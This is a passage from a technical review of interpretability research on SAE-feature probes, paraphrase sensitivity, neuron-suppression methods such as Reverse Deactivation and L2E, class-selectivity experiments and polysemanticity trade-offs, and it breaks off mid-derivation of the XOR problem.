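The best result for SAE features comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped the Japanese technology group Rakuten detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agent. The classifiers had to label every token in both English and Japanese text. To protect customers' privacy, the classifiers were trained only on synthetic messages, but they had to work on real ones.

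Probes on SAE features found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations, and their performance dropped less between synthetic text and real messages. They also beat attention-based probes similar to those that eliminated the SAEs' advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at marking the exact extent of each item, and beat them when finding half of an item counted as correct. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

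Goodfire also tested wrong labels by changing between 1% and 50% of the labels on personal data to another type of personal data, such as "phone" to "address". SAE probes generally did better, even on English text alone. These changes never relabelled personal data as ordinary text, so they didn't affect the distinction that matters most for filtering messages.

The type of classifier probably contributed to the advantage. Goodfire classified the SAE features with a random forest, which combines many decision trees that each split on one input at a time. A tree can find phone numbers with one split if a single feature marks them, but it needs many splits to approximate the same information when it lies along a direction that mixes thousands of raw activations. A random forest can therefore benefit directly from having one concept per feature, unlike a linear probe with a penalty on squared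 weights.

The label-noise tests also put raw activations at a disadvantage. In the main comparison, Goodfire used boosted trees on raw activations after finding that they outperformed logistic regression and random forests. But in the label-noise tests, it used random forests for nearly all the raw-activation probes. Some of the advantage of sparse autoencoder features under label noise may therefore come from comparing them with a weaker classifier.

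Goodfire suggests other reasons for its unusual result, including the larger change from training to test data, the token-by-token task and the Japanese text. On synthetic English messages with correct labels, SAE features gave no advantage. Goodfire also suggests that its smaller SAE may have contributed, since it had eight features for each activation and most earlier studies used 32. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE width made little difference, but they tested this on familiar text.

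### Finding and removing misleading cues

SAE features may also help a classifier generalise by letting a person see what it relies on. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed SHIFT, a method for cases where a misleading cue perfectly predicts the training labels. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did.

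SHIFT estimates how much the classifier's performance would change if each SAE feature were set to zero, and lists the most influential features. A person then reads texts that activate each feature and decides whether the feature is relevant. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant, such as those that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data without those features.

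The table shows results on a balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50%. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
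| 55 SAE features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 SAE features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The classifier became nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so Marks and colleagues couldn't choose which ones to remove by what they represented. They instead used the balanced labels to find the neurons that most influenced gender predictions, but removing those still worked much less well.

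A simpler method, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training, did about as well as SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that a classifier trained this way reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, but it used an earlier layer than SHIFT's classifier. At the same layer, deletion reached 86.5% overall, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT after retraining.

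The same critique found that SHIFT relied heavily on individual words. Removing only the 10 features that respond to tokens before the model has processed their context gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. So the experiment shows that SHIFT can remove a cue carried by particular words, but it is weaker evidence that SHIFT could remove a subtler cue, such as flattery in a classifier meant to judge accuracy. According to the critique, later studies had promising results on more complex datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings.

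SHIFT can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, whereas deleting words requires knowing the cue in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue more generally, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones, which would reconcile the positive and negative results.

Ordinary probes can sometimes reveal hidden cues too. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They made the same discovery with a logistic regression probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what it responded to most. Kantamneni and Engels found using the SAE considerably easier, partly because descriptions of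 its features were already available. They also doubt that the probe would reveal a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important one.

### Do SAE features survive a change of wording?

A feature that fires on one version of a sentence but not on another with the same meaning is a poor basis for a classifier. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably a feature fires on texts similar to those that activate it, which they call its sensitivity. They had language models write the similar texts. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to fire on them, although people confirmed that the texts were similar. In all seven SAE designs tested, average sensitivity fell as the SAEs became wider. This is consistent with Goodfire's suggestion that a smaller SAE generalises better.

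The usual tests of monosemanticity can miss this problem because they start from the texts that activate a feature. If a feature fires only on texts about fraud but misses half of them, every example that activates it will be about fraud, so the feature will look right.

Some SAEs make such failures more likely by keeping a fixed number of features for each token. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives an example in which changing "favorite color" to "most cherished color" moved one feature from 128th to 205th in strength. An SAE that keeps only the 128 strongest features would therefore set it to zero after the paraphrase. The paper's proposed fix is an added training term meant to make the ranking of features more stable.

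An attacker can exploit this instability. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes to the input could usually manipulate SAE features without notably affecting the underlying model's activations. One possible reason is that a small drop in activation can switch off a feature that was only just above the SAE's cut-off. The attacks targeted SAE features, so they don't show whether a probe on raw activations would resist an attack designed for it.

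*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, the training data might combine concepts 1 and 2, and concepts 2 and 3, while the test data combines 1 and 3. The paper proposes sparse coding, which runs a new search on each input for the few features that best explain it, while an SAE applies the same encoder to every input.

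These weaknesses also limit what we can conclude from the text results about monosemantic features in general. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from known features and found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. If SAEs are this incomplete on language models too, an SAE probe may fail because the SAE learned a poor set of features. But better SAEs might not change the result. In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a reader doubts that even an ideal SAE would do well in this kind of test. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

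### Why do the image and text results differ?

Zhang and colleagues' SAE helped greatly with wrong labels on ImageNet-100, but the main comparisons differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Model and task | Ordinary classifier | Wrong training labels | Result with SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, 100 image classes | Linear probe, no reported tuning | Up to 90% | Much better under heavy noise |
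| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, 113 yes-or-no tasks | Tuned logistic regression and four other methods | Up to 50% | No better on average |
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B chat model, harmful requests | Linear probe | None added | Worse on unfamiliar prompts |
| Goodfire | Llama-3.1-8B, personal data in each token | Tree-based and attention probes | Up to 50% | Better on real messages and under noise |

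Differences in regularisation are the most likely explanation for the disagreement about wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths for logistic regression on each task. A strong penalty limits how far an ordinary probe can fit wrong labels, which leaves less for the SAE to improve. Zhang and colleagues report no such tuning, so their SAE may have limited this fitting when their ordinary probe did not.

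A given noise rate is more severe when there are fewer classes, which makes the difference in noise rates less important. With 100 classes and 90% noise, the right label is still by far the most common. With two classes and 40% noise, it is only one and a half times as common as the wrong label, and at 50% the labels contain no information. The text experiments therefore included very severe noise, and SAE features still gave no advantage on average.

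Model size could matter, because a large language model may already represent many concepts so clearly that an ordinary probe would gain little from SAE features. The near-perfect detection of harmful requests fits this explanation. But *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE features beat the original features on unfamiliar images even with DINOv2, a larger and stronger image model than ResNet-18. The paper suggests that training the SAEs on ImageNet may have made the classes easier to learn.

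That suggests the studies also differ in how well the SAE's training data matched the task. Goodfire trained its SAE on both English and Japanese, while the SAEs that missed "living room" in French had learned mostly from English. Smith and colleagues' SAEs improved after training on chats. Relevant unlabelled data may therefore explain part of the SAEs' success, whether or not their features are monosemantic. Researchers could check this by giving the ordinary probe the same unlabelled data. For instance, they could use the data to find the activations' main directions of variation, then fit the probe to those.

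## Does suppressing monosemantic neurons improve performance?

Suppressing neurons that score as monosemantic has produced small gains, but no experiment has yet shown that having fewer single-concept neurons caused them. Wang and colleagues, who devised the Monosemantic Scale, raised a language model's average score by 0.6 points out of 100. Their method left a large image classifier's accuracy unchanged until they tuned it. A follow-up that suppressed activations during pretraining gained about one percentage point. Both methods pick out rare, large activations, regardless of what those activations represent. In older experiments that controlled how strongly neurons favour one class, less selective networks were often more accurate on ordinary and corrupted images but easier to attack.

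### Why switching a neuron off can strengthen it

Wang and colleagues compare a small model to a pupil who memorises the answers to ten integrals, and a large one to an adult who has learned how to integrate. On this view, monosemantic neurons are a form of rote memory that models rely on less as they get larger. They asked whether training could deliberately reduce the number of these neurons in a model of any size.

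They wanted each selected neuron to respond less strongly to its feature, and the later layers to rely on it less. The obvious approach is to train the network with the neuron's activation replaced by its average. Suppose a neuron averages 1 but takes the value 7 on a picture of a cat. If the later layers receive 1 instead of 7, they have to use other neurons to detect the cat, which achieves the second aim.

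The first aim depends on how the replacement affects the gradient, which determines how training changes the earlier layers. There are three ways to replace an activation z with its average z̄. Square brackets mark a quantity that training treats as a constant.

- **Constant:** z′ = [z̄]. No gradient reaches the earlier layers through this neuron, so they don't learn to change it.
- **Shift:** z′ = z + [z̄ − z]. In the example, this is z − 6. The later layers did better with 7 than with 1, so the gradient asks for a higher value. The earlier layers can raise z′ from 1 to 2 only by raising z from 7 to 8, which strengthens the neuron.
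- **Reverse Deactivation:** z′ = −z + [z̄ + z]. In the example, this is 8 − z. The later layers again receive 1 and ask for more, but the earlier layers now have to lower z from 7 to 6.

Reverse Deactivation therefore uses the model's reliance on a neuron to weaken that neuron. This works only if the large activation was useful. If the activation was a mistake, the gradient may point towards a value lower than 1, and reversing its sign would then push z above 7. Wang and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming a trained model whose loss rises as the neuron's value moves away from the original.

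They checked the effect on an image classifier by updating the model on an input and then measuring the same neuron's Monosemantic Scale on that input again. On average, the score fell by 0.013% with Reverse Deactivation and 0.003% with ordinary training, and rose by 0.017% with the constant and 0.044% with the shift. The changes are tiny because the learning rate was very low, but their order matches the theory. These measurements cover a single update and don't show that the finished model had fewer single-concept neurons.

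### Gains before and after tuning

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three models. They fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They tested Swin-B, an image classifier with 88 million parameters, on ImageNet. The third model forecasts rainfall in Hong Kong from radar images, and its error measure gives more weight to heavy rain. In the untuned version, they suppressed only the highest-scoring neuron in each batch (an appendix says for each sample). They applied suppression in a few layers during training and removed it for testing.

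| Method | GLUE average | Swin-B accuracy | Rainfall error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 85.1 | 309.96 |
| Constant | 79.6 | 84.6 | 309.83 |
| Shift | 79.8 | 85.1 | 310.13 |
| Reverse Deactivation | 80.2 | 85.1 | 309.94 |
| Reverse Deactivation, tuned | 80.5 | 85.2 | 298.16 |

Without tuning, only GLUE shows a clear difference. Wang and colleagues took the original BERT scores from the paper that introduced the model, so part of the 0.6-point gain could come from differences in fine-tuning. They ran the constant and the shift themselves, which makes those comparisons fairer, and Reverse Deactivation still scores 0.6 points higher than the constant and 0.4 higher than the shift. But two of the nine GLUE scores, for judging grammar (CoLA) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), account for most of the gain over the original. Both tasks have small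 training sets, on which BERT's results can vary noticeably between runs.

The shift's results don't fit the hypothesis well. The shift made the selected neurons stronger, so it should have lowered performance if such neurons were harmful. Instead, it scored slightly above the original on GLUE and matched it on Swin-B. All three replacements force the later layers to do without a neuron they would normally use, which could improve performance regardless of what the neuron represents.

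Wang and colleagues tuned their method by varying how many neurons they suppressed, from 1 to 100, and how strongly, and kept the best of 25 combinations. They don't state which data they used to choose it. The tuned version reduced the rainfall error by 3.8%, compared with less than 0.01% for the untuned version. For the tuned version, they report p-values of 0.02 for GLUE, 0.07 for ImageNet and 0.06 for rainfall, with no correction for choosing among 25 settings. The ImageNet value appears to be based on three differences, of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points, one for each size of the Swin model.

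They expected suppression to help more during pretraining, when a model is still acquiring general abilities. In a small test, they pretrained the rainfall model with suppression and then fine-tuned it normally. Its error was 305.96, compared with 309.96 for a model with no suppression at either stage. Pretraining a large language model was beyond their budget.

### Suppression during pretraining

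Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) took this next step in *Learning Towards Emergence* with a method they call L2E. They trained Pythia language models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters for 14,300 steps each, a tenth of the normal length. They suppressed the highest-scoring 2% of what they call neurons in each of two middle layers.

In this setting, Reverse Deactivation lowered average scores on prompts without worked examples by 16% at the smallest model size, 7.3% at the middle one and 3.6% at the largest, relative to the plain model. The researchers explain that early in training, a large activation is often a mistake rather than something the model has learned to use. L2E instead adds log (z − z̄)² to the loss for each selected activation, which pulls the activation towards its average whether or not it is useful. It also replaces the ranking of all activations with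 a moving threshold, which cut the extra training time at the largest size from 27% to 1.5%.

They compared L2E with the plain model and with dropout, a standard regulariser that here set a random 20% of activations to zero during training. The table shows average accuracy over three multiple-choice tests, calculated from their individual scores. PIQA covers physical common sense, while SciQ and ARC-Challenge cover science.

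| Model | Worked examples in prompt | Plain | Dropout | L2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | None | 46.7 | 46.5 | 47.8 |
| 70M | Five | 39.1 | 39.3 | 40.9 |
| 410M | None | 52.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| 410M | Five | 44.2 | 44.1 | 44.8 |
| 2.8B | None | 56.4 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| 2.8B | Five | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.1 |

L2E's average relative gain over the plain model is 2.0% without worked examples and 2.3% with five, or about one percentage point in both cases. Dropout gained about 0.2 points on average, although it tied with L2E for the 410M model without examples. Dropout beat the plain model in nine of the 18 individual comparisons, while L2E beat it in 17, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

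The size of L2E's gain is uncertain. Each test has between 1,000 and about 1,800 questions, so most scores have a standard error of more than one point. The main results also don't show how much scores vary between training runs. Some of the reporting is doubtful too. The 70M dropout model's scores with five worked examples appear again in an appendix as an L2E variant's, so at least one row must be wrong. Adding five examples lowered the plain 2.8B model's SciQ score from 79.1% to 48.1%, although examples normally help.

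The ARC-Challenge scores are the hardest to interpret. They range from 17% to 24%, while random guessing would score about 25% because almost all the questions have four options. The test contains only questions that simple methods based on retrieval and word association get wrong, so a weak language model that relies on such associations will choose wrong answers more often than random guessing would. The rise from 17.1% to 18.8% with L2E at the smallest size could mean that the model knows more science or that it is worse at associating words.

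Reverse Deactivation shows that the second possibility is real. At the same size, it made the model clearly worse, cutting the SciQ score from 64.3% to 44.6% and the PIQA score from 58.9% to 54.2%, yet it raised the ARC-Challenge score to 18.9%, the highest of the three methods compared.

L2E also lowered scores in five of six comparisons on ARC-Easy, the easier half of the same collection. Wang and colleagues suggest that suppression helps with hard problems and hurts with easy ones because monosemantic neurons work like memorised answers. But a slight loss of word association would produce the same pattern. PIQA and SciQ still improved by about one point on average, so ARC-Challenge doesn't account for the whole gain. If ARC-Easy replaces ARC-Challenge, however, the average gain over the three tests falls to about half a point.

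Results on MMLU, which also has four options per question, were all between 23% and 25.4%. The researchers don't attribute the small differences to L2E.

### Single-concept neurons or rare, large activations?

The L2E study provides the first substantial check of whether the Monosemantic Scale, which scores how unusual an activation is, identifies single-concept neurons. The researchers used labelled text to find neurons that respond to one feature, such as a particular language or Python code. These neurons scored much higher on text with their feature than on other text, and usually higher than randomly chosen neurons scored on their best-matching features. The scale therefore detects single-concept neurons, but the method's effect also depends on what else the scale detects.

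L2E selects activation values rather than whole neurons. The paper counts 5,242,880 neurons in a layer of the 2.8B model, which is the width of the hidden state (2,560) multiplied by the 2,048 tokens in a training text. The "2% of neurons" are therefore the most unusual 2% of the values in a layer, and L2E may penalise a coordinate on one token but not on the next. If a coordinate's values followed a bell curve, about 2% would lie more than 2.3 standard deviations from the average. L2E would penalise those values even if the coordinate mixed hundreds of concepts.

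The method also acts on the hidden state that each transformer block outputs. The coordinates of this hidden state are less likely to represent single concepts than the MLP neurons, whose values have just passed through a nonlinear function.

The L2E researchers estimated how often their method selects the wrong activations, which they call the "false killing rate". For each neuron, they found the labelled feature with the highest average score, then calculated the share of selected activations that occurred on texts without that feature. When they selected the top 1% of activations in the 70M model, the rate was 5.2% on text labelled by natural language, 21.8% on text labelled by source and 67% on text labelled by programming language. They attribute the higher rates to poor feature labels, which is plausible, since a neuron may respond to a real concept that isn't on the list. Still, most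 of the activations selected on code had no demonstrated link to the neuron's highest-scoring feature.

A control could test whether single-concept neurons matter for L2E. An experimenter could rotate the hidden state at random, apply the same penalty to the most unusual 2% of the rotated values, and otherwise train the model as before. If performance rose by the same amount, the gain wouldn't depend on what individual neurons represent.

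### Do larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons?

The original hypothesis also assumes that monosemanticity declines as models grow. Yan and colleagues object that the decline isn't steady. By the weight-and-bias measure, Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, as the hypothesis predicts, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. The GPT-2 family shows no consistent trend either.

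Wang and colleagues replied with tests on six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They picked 1,000 random neurons from each model and found which of nine labelled features gave each neuron its highest average score. They then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the neuron's scores on that feature with its scores on all texts. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. The gap generally shrank as the models grew, on all three sets of labels. The average score on each neuron's highest-scoring feature also fell.

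This is better evidence of a trend than the original experiment with the French neuron, but the statistic can fall for reasons other than a loss of monosemanticity. Suppose one text in nine is French, and a neuron switches on for every French text and no other. Its statistic is 8/9, or about 0.89. A neuron that switches on only for a tenth of the French texts, such as recipes, has a statistic of about 0.09, although it is at least as monosemantic. A larger model with room for narrower concepts could therefore look less monosemantic when the list has only nine broad features.

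Narrower neurons wouldn't explain the fall in average scores, because the recipe neuron's average over all French texts is slightly higher than the first neuron's. A smaller proportion of neurons that favour a given topic could explain it. If a small model and a model with ten times as many neurons each have 20 neurons for French, a random sample from the larger model will contain far fewer of them. Both sides may therefore be right about what they measured, since Yan and colleagues measured how crowded the weights look and L2E measured how strongly a typical neuron favours a broad topic.

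Even if monosemanticity declined steadily as models grew, that wouldn't show that the decline improves performance. Larger models also have more layers, wider layers and lower loss, any of which could reduce measured monosemanticity as a side effect.

### Earlier experiments with class selectivity

Researchers studied this question before the field used the term "monosemanticity". In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied how much networks rely on single directions, meaning single neurons or fixed combinations of them. They trained image classifiers on data with some of the labels shuffled, then switched off more and more neurons in random order. Networks that had memorised wrong labels lost accuracy on their training data faster than networks trained on correct labels, and were also more sensitive to random noise added to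 all their neurons at once.

The pattern appeared even when every label was correct. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best withstood the loss of neurons better than the five that generalised worst. But withstanding this loss is a measure of how much of a network's capacity is in use, not what each neuron represents. A network that memorises thousands of arbitrary labels uses more of its directions, so any damage is more likely to affect one it uses.

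Morcos and colleagues compared each neuron's class selectivity with the harm done by switching it off. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, mainly because of the early layers. They also found that batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations within each batch and usually improves generalisation, made neurons less class-selective. They suggested that highly selective neurons might be harmful, but cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes rather than features.

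Other researchers soon questioned what such experiments can show. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) recount in *Selectivity considered harmful* that Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single neurons, but found signs that selectivity was useful when they removed many neurons together. If several neurons detect cats, removing one does little harm. Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective neuron lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, so overall accuracy stayed much the same. More generally, switching off a neuron after training cannot show whether the network needed to learn it.

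Leavitt and Morcos therefore controlled selectivity during training. They minimised

L = cross-entropy − α × (average class selectivity),

so a negative α makes neurons less selective and a positive α makes them more selective. They trained 20 networks at each setting, which makes the results more reliable than most in this literature.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a ResNet-18 had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to about its original level at 0.12 and was worse below 0.10. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a strong setting reduced it to about 25%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network could lose more than half of its selectivity without becoming less accurate, and losing nearly all of it reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

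A network might reduce this penalty by rotating its features, so that no single neuron is selective but a combination of neurons still is. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the training did more than make individual neurons polysemantic by rotating the features.

But class selectivity is a poor measure of monosemanticity, as the fur neuron example showed. Penalising selectivity may therefore encourage neurons that detect parts and textures shared by many classes, and these neurons can be monosemantic. Forcing every neuron to prefer one class would discourage such neurons, which could explain why it harms performance so much.

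A later study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), suggests that the importance of selectivity may also depend on the stage of training. In early and intermediate layers, class selectivity rose sharply during the first few epochs (passes through the data), then fell quickly before settling at a level specific to each layer. Switching off selective neurons did much more harm during that early peak than later in training. The study concludes that these neurons help training succeed and that those present at the end are mostly a remnant of the early phase. This would explain why Morcos and colleagues, who examined trained networks, found selective neurons unimportant.

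### Random corruption and deliberate attacks

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used the same training method to study robustness. They tested a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet photographs damaged by blur, noise, changes in brightness and other corruptions. Lowering selectivity raised average accuracy from 13.5% to 17% and improved accuracy on all 15 types of corruption. A ResNet-50 improved on 14 of 15 types, and a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 improved on 14 of 19. The gains remained after they controlled for accuracy on clean images.

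Networks with lower selectivity lost more accuracy, however, when an attacker used the network's gradients to find the most harmful change to an image. Training on attacked images in turn made neurons more selective, while AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, made them less selective. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

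The researchers propose that a selective network is harder to attack because a single change to the image is less likely to move many of its neurons at once. The neurons' sensitivity to changes varied more from image to image and from neuron to neuron, and the network's output was less sensitive to small changes overall. Uninformative gradients, which can make a network look robust because the attack fails to find its weaknesses, may explain part of the result, but the researchers ruled them out as the full explanation. Stronger attacks might also narrow the gap, since the step-by-step attack moved each pixel by only 0.0001 at a time and would need more than 600 steps to use its full budget of 16/255.

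The corruption result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that non-negative contrastive learning, which raised semantic consistency, also improved accuracy on corrupted images by about two points. This may be because Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in every layer except the last, while Zhang and colleagues constrained only the output of a network trained without labels. Early layers detect edges and textures that almost every class contains, so lowering class selectivity there needn't make neurons less monosemantic. But Leavitt and Morcos reported in their first paper that restricting the penalty to the last three layers had similar effects on clean accuracy, so the choice of layers may explain only part of the difference.

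### Is the gain ordinary regularisation?

Ordinary regularisation could explain much of the gain in BERT and in the class-selectivity experiments. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average resembles dropout applied to the most unusual activation, because later layers no longer receive the original value. BERT's gains were largest on two tasks with little training data, where overfitting is most likely. Similarly, lower selectivity improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which had 450 training images per class, but not on CIFAR-10, which had 4,500. Testing this explanation would require comparing each method with dropout and weight decay tuned just as carefully.

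Reduced overfitting is a less likely explanation for L2E's gain. At Pythia's usual batch size, L2E's shortened training covers about 30 billion of the roughly 200 billion tokens in the dataset, so the models rarely see the same text twice and have little chance to memorise it. That may be why dropout helped so little, and it makes dropout a weak baseline. If L2E's gain is real, it may instead come from the penalty limiting extreme activations, which would make early training steadier.

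DecPO, the preference-training method, gives another reason to doubt that monosemanticity is responsible. It was meant to increase monosemanticity, while Wang and colleagues' method was meant to reduce it, yet both reportedly improved performance. The models and tasks differ, so more monosemanticity could help in one case and less in the other. But neither team's measure establishes how many concepts a neuron represents, and each method changes activations in ways that could help for other reasons.

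## Under what conditions should separated features generalise better?

Features are separated when each concept has its own neuron or its own direction. Separation is most likely to improve generalisation when the model has enough capacity to separate the features, labelled data are scarce, and the right answer depends on a few concepts taken one at a time. Proofs and small simulations support these conditions, but nobody appears to have tested them together in a large network. Separation isn't enough for a model to handle new combinations of familiar things, and models with well-separated features have mostly failed to do so.

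### What monosemantic units cost a sparse autoencoder

In the toy model of superposition, a network lets cats and cars share a neuron because they rarely appear together. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe a different reason for mixing, which applies to concepts that often appear together. They judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by three quantities:

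- **Rate (R)** is the average number of active units per input. A low rate means a short description.
- **Distortion (D)** is the average squared error when the SAE rebuilds the original activations.
- **Polysemanticity (P)** is the average over all units of 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity between the unit's direction and the closest true concept. A unit aligned with one concept scores 0, and an even mixture of two concepts at right angles scores 0.5.

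Let R*(D₀, P₀) be the lowest rate an SAE can reach with distortion no higher than D₀ and polysemanticity no higher than P₀. Their most general theorem is that lowering P₀ never lowers R*, though R* can stay the same. This is because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, so the lowest rate among them can't fall. The same would be true of any extra requirement, however arbitrary.

To show that the disadvantage is often real, Mencattini and colleagues also assume that concepts are either fully present or absent, that their directions are at right angles, and that each unit represents a plain sum of concepts. Every active unit in a good monosemantic SAE then accounts for exactly one concept in the input, so D + R equals the average number of concepts per input.

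An example, not from the paper, shows how mixing can beat this. Suppose cats appear in 20% of images and cars in another 20%, never in the same image. Whiskers are visible in 15% of images, always on a cat. An SAE with two units doesn't have enough units to represent all three concepts separately. The best monosemantic choice is to represent cats and cars and ignore whiskers. Alternatively, one unit can fire when a cat and its whiskers are both visible, and reconstruct both.

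| Two units | Active units per image | Error | Error if whiskers are visible in only 5% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat; car | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cat with whiskers; car | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

On the original images, the merged SAE is more accurate and sparser. Images contain 0.55 concepts on average, so a monosemantic SAE would need a third unit and at least 0.50 active units per image to bring its error down to 0.05. Mencattini and colleagues prove a general version of this lower bound. Their theorem assumes that no monosemantic SAE can match the best mixed one at the same rate, so it quantifies the monosemantic SAE's disadvantage but doesn't prove that there is one.

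They also work out when merging helps in a three-concept case like this one. A merged unit for cats and whiskers does better than a unit for cats alone if cats appear with visible whiskers more often than without. This depends on how often the two occur together, not on their correlation, so even two independent concepts can be worth merging if each is present 70% of the time. The distinction matters less for rare concepts, because one is unlikely to accompany another more than half the time unless the two are strongly correlated.

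The last column of the table gives a reason to expect separated features to generalise better. If the SAE is later applied to photographs of cats from behind, where whiskers are rarely visible, the ranking reverses because the merged unit relies on a regularity in the training images that no longer holds. The paper's theory assumes that the data stay the same, so it doesn't cover such shifts.

Adding units doesn't remove the pressure to merge features. With three units, a monosemantic SAE rebuilds every image perfectly with 0.55 active units on average. An SAE with one unit for cats with whiskers, one for cats without and one for cars also rebuilds every image perfectly, but with only 0.40 active units on average. As long as training rewards sparsity, a larger SAE may still learn units that mix features.

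Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts, adding penalties of different strengths to make the units monosemantic. The best achievable trade-off between rate and distortion got worse as the limit on polysemanticity tightened. But the data had only six dimensions, so the 20 concept directions must have overlapped, while the theory assumes they don't. That overlap could explain some of the worsening.

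They conclude that making SAEs more monosemantic without worsening the other two quantities requires different training data, not a different architecture or training method. This follows only for an SAE that is already as good as possible. Most SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed nearly all the known features, so there may be plenty of room to improve all three at once.

The theorem doesn't imply that a monosemantic network would be less accurate. An SAE only describes a network, and distortion counts every concept equally, including those that a task doesn't need. A classifier that only has to tell cats from cars loses no accuracy if its features omit whiskers. Training also doesn't usually penalise a network for each active neuron, whereas an SAE's training objective includes sparsity. The more relevant argument about whole networks comes from Elhage and colleagues,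 who say that a network without superposition has room for fewer features.

### A doubtful test of interpretability measures

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers can't calculate P for one. Mencattini and colleagues propose using their theorem to check the substitutes for P. They compare pairs of SAEs in which the first has lower rate and distortion than the second, or is lower on one and equal on the other. They argue that a faithful measure should rate the first SAE as at least as polysemantic as the second.

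They applied the test to nine measures on SAEs for Google's Gemma. A measure that ranks pairs at random would fail half the time. The measure based on a language model's written explanations failed for 89% of pairs with one SAE design and 99% with another. Three measures did better than chance on the first design, though one did so only slightly, and only one measure did better than chance on the second.

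These failures are weaker evidence than they look. The theorem concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible within each budget, but the test compares SAEs that weren't trained to minimise polysemanticity. An SAE that is worse on both rate and distortion may simply be a bad SAE whose units are also more polysemantic. A good measure should then rate it as more polysemantic, and the test would count that as a failure.

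### Mixed neurons and the XOR problem

Neuroscientists have studied a related trade-off by asking what information one neuron can extract from the activity of many others. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several variables, such as which picture an animal sees now and which it saw earlier. The mixing is linear if the variables' effects add up, and nonlinear if the effect of one depends on the value of another.

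Miller and Fusi (2013) explain the value of nonlinear mixing with a memory task. An animal sees picture A or B, and later sees A′ or B′. A readout neuron should respond only to the related pairs, A with A′ and B with B′. This is a form of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which the answer depends on whether two things match and not on either alone.

Let x₁ be 1 if the first picture is A and 0 if it is B, and let x₂ be 1 if the second is A′ and 0 if it is B′. Suppose a readout responds when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Responding to both related pairs requires

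b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0,

which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Staying silent for the other two pairs requires

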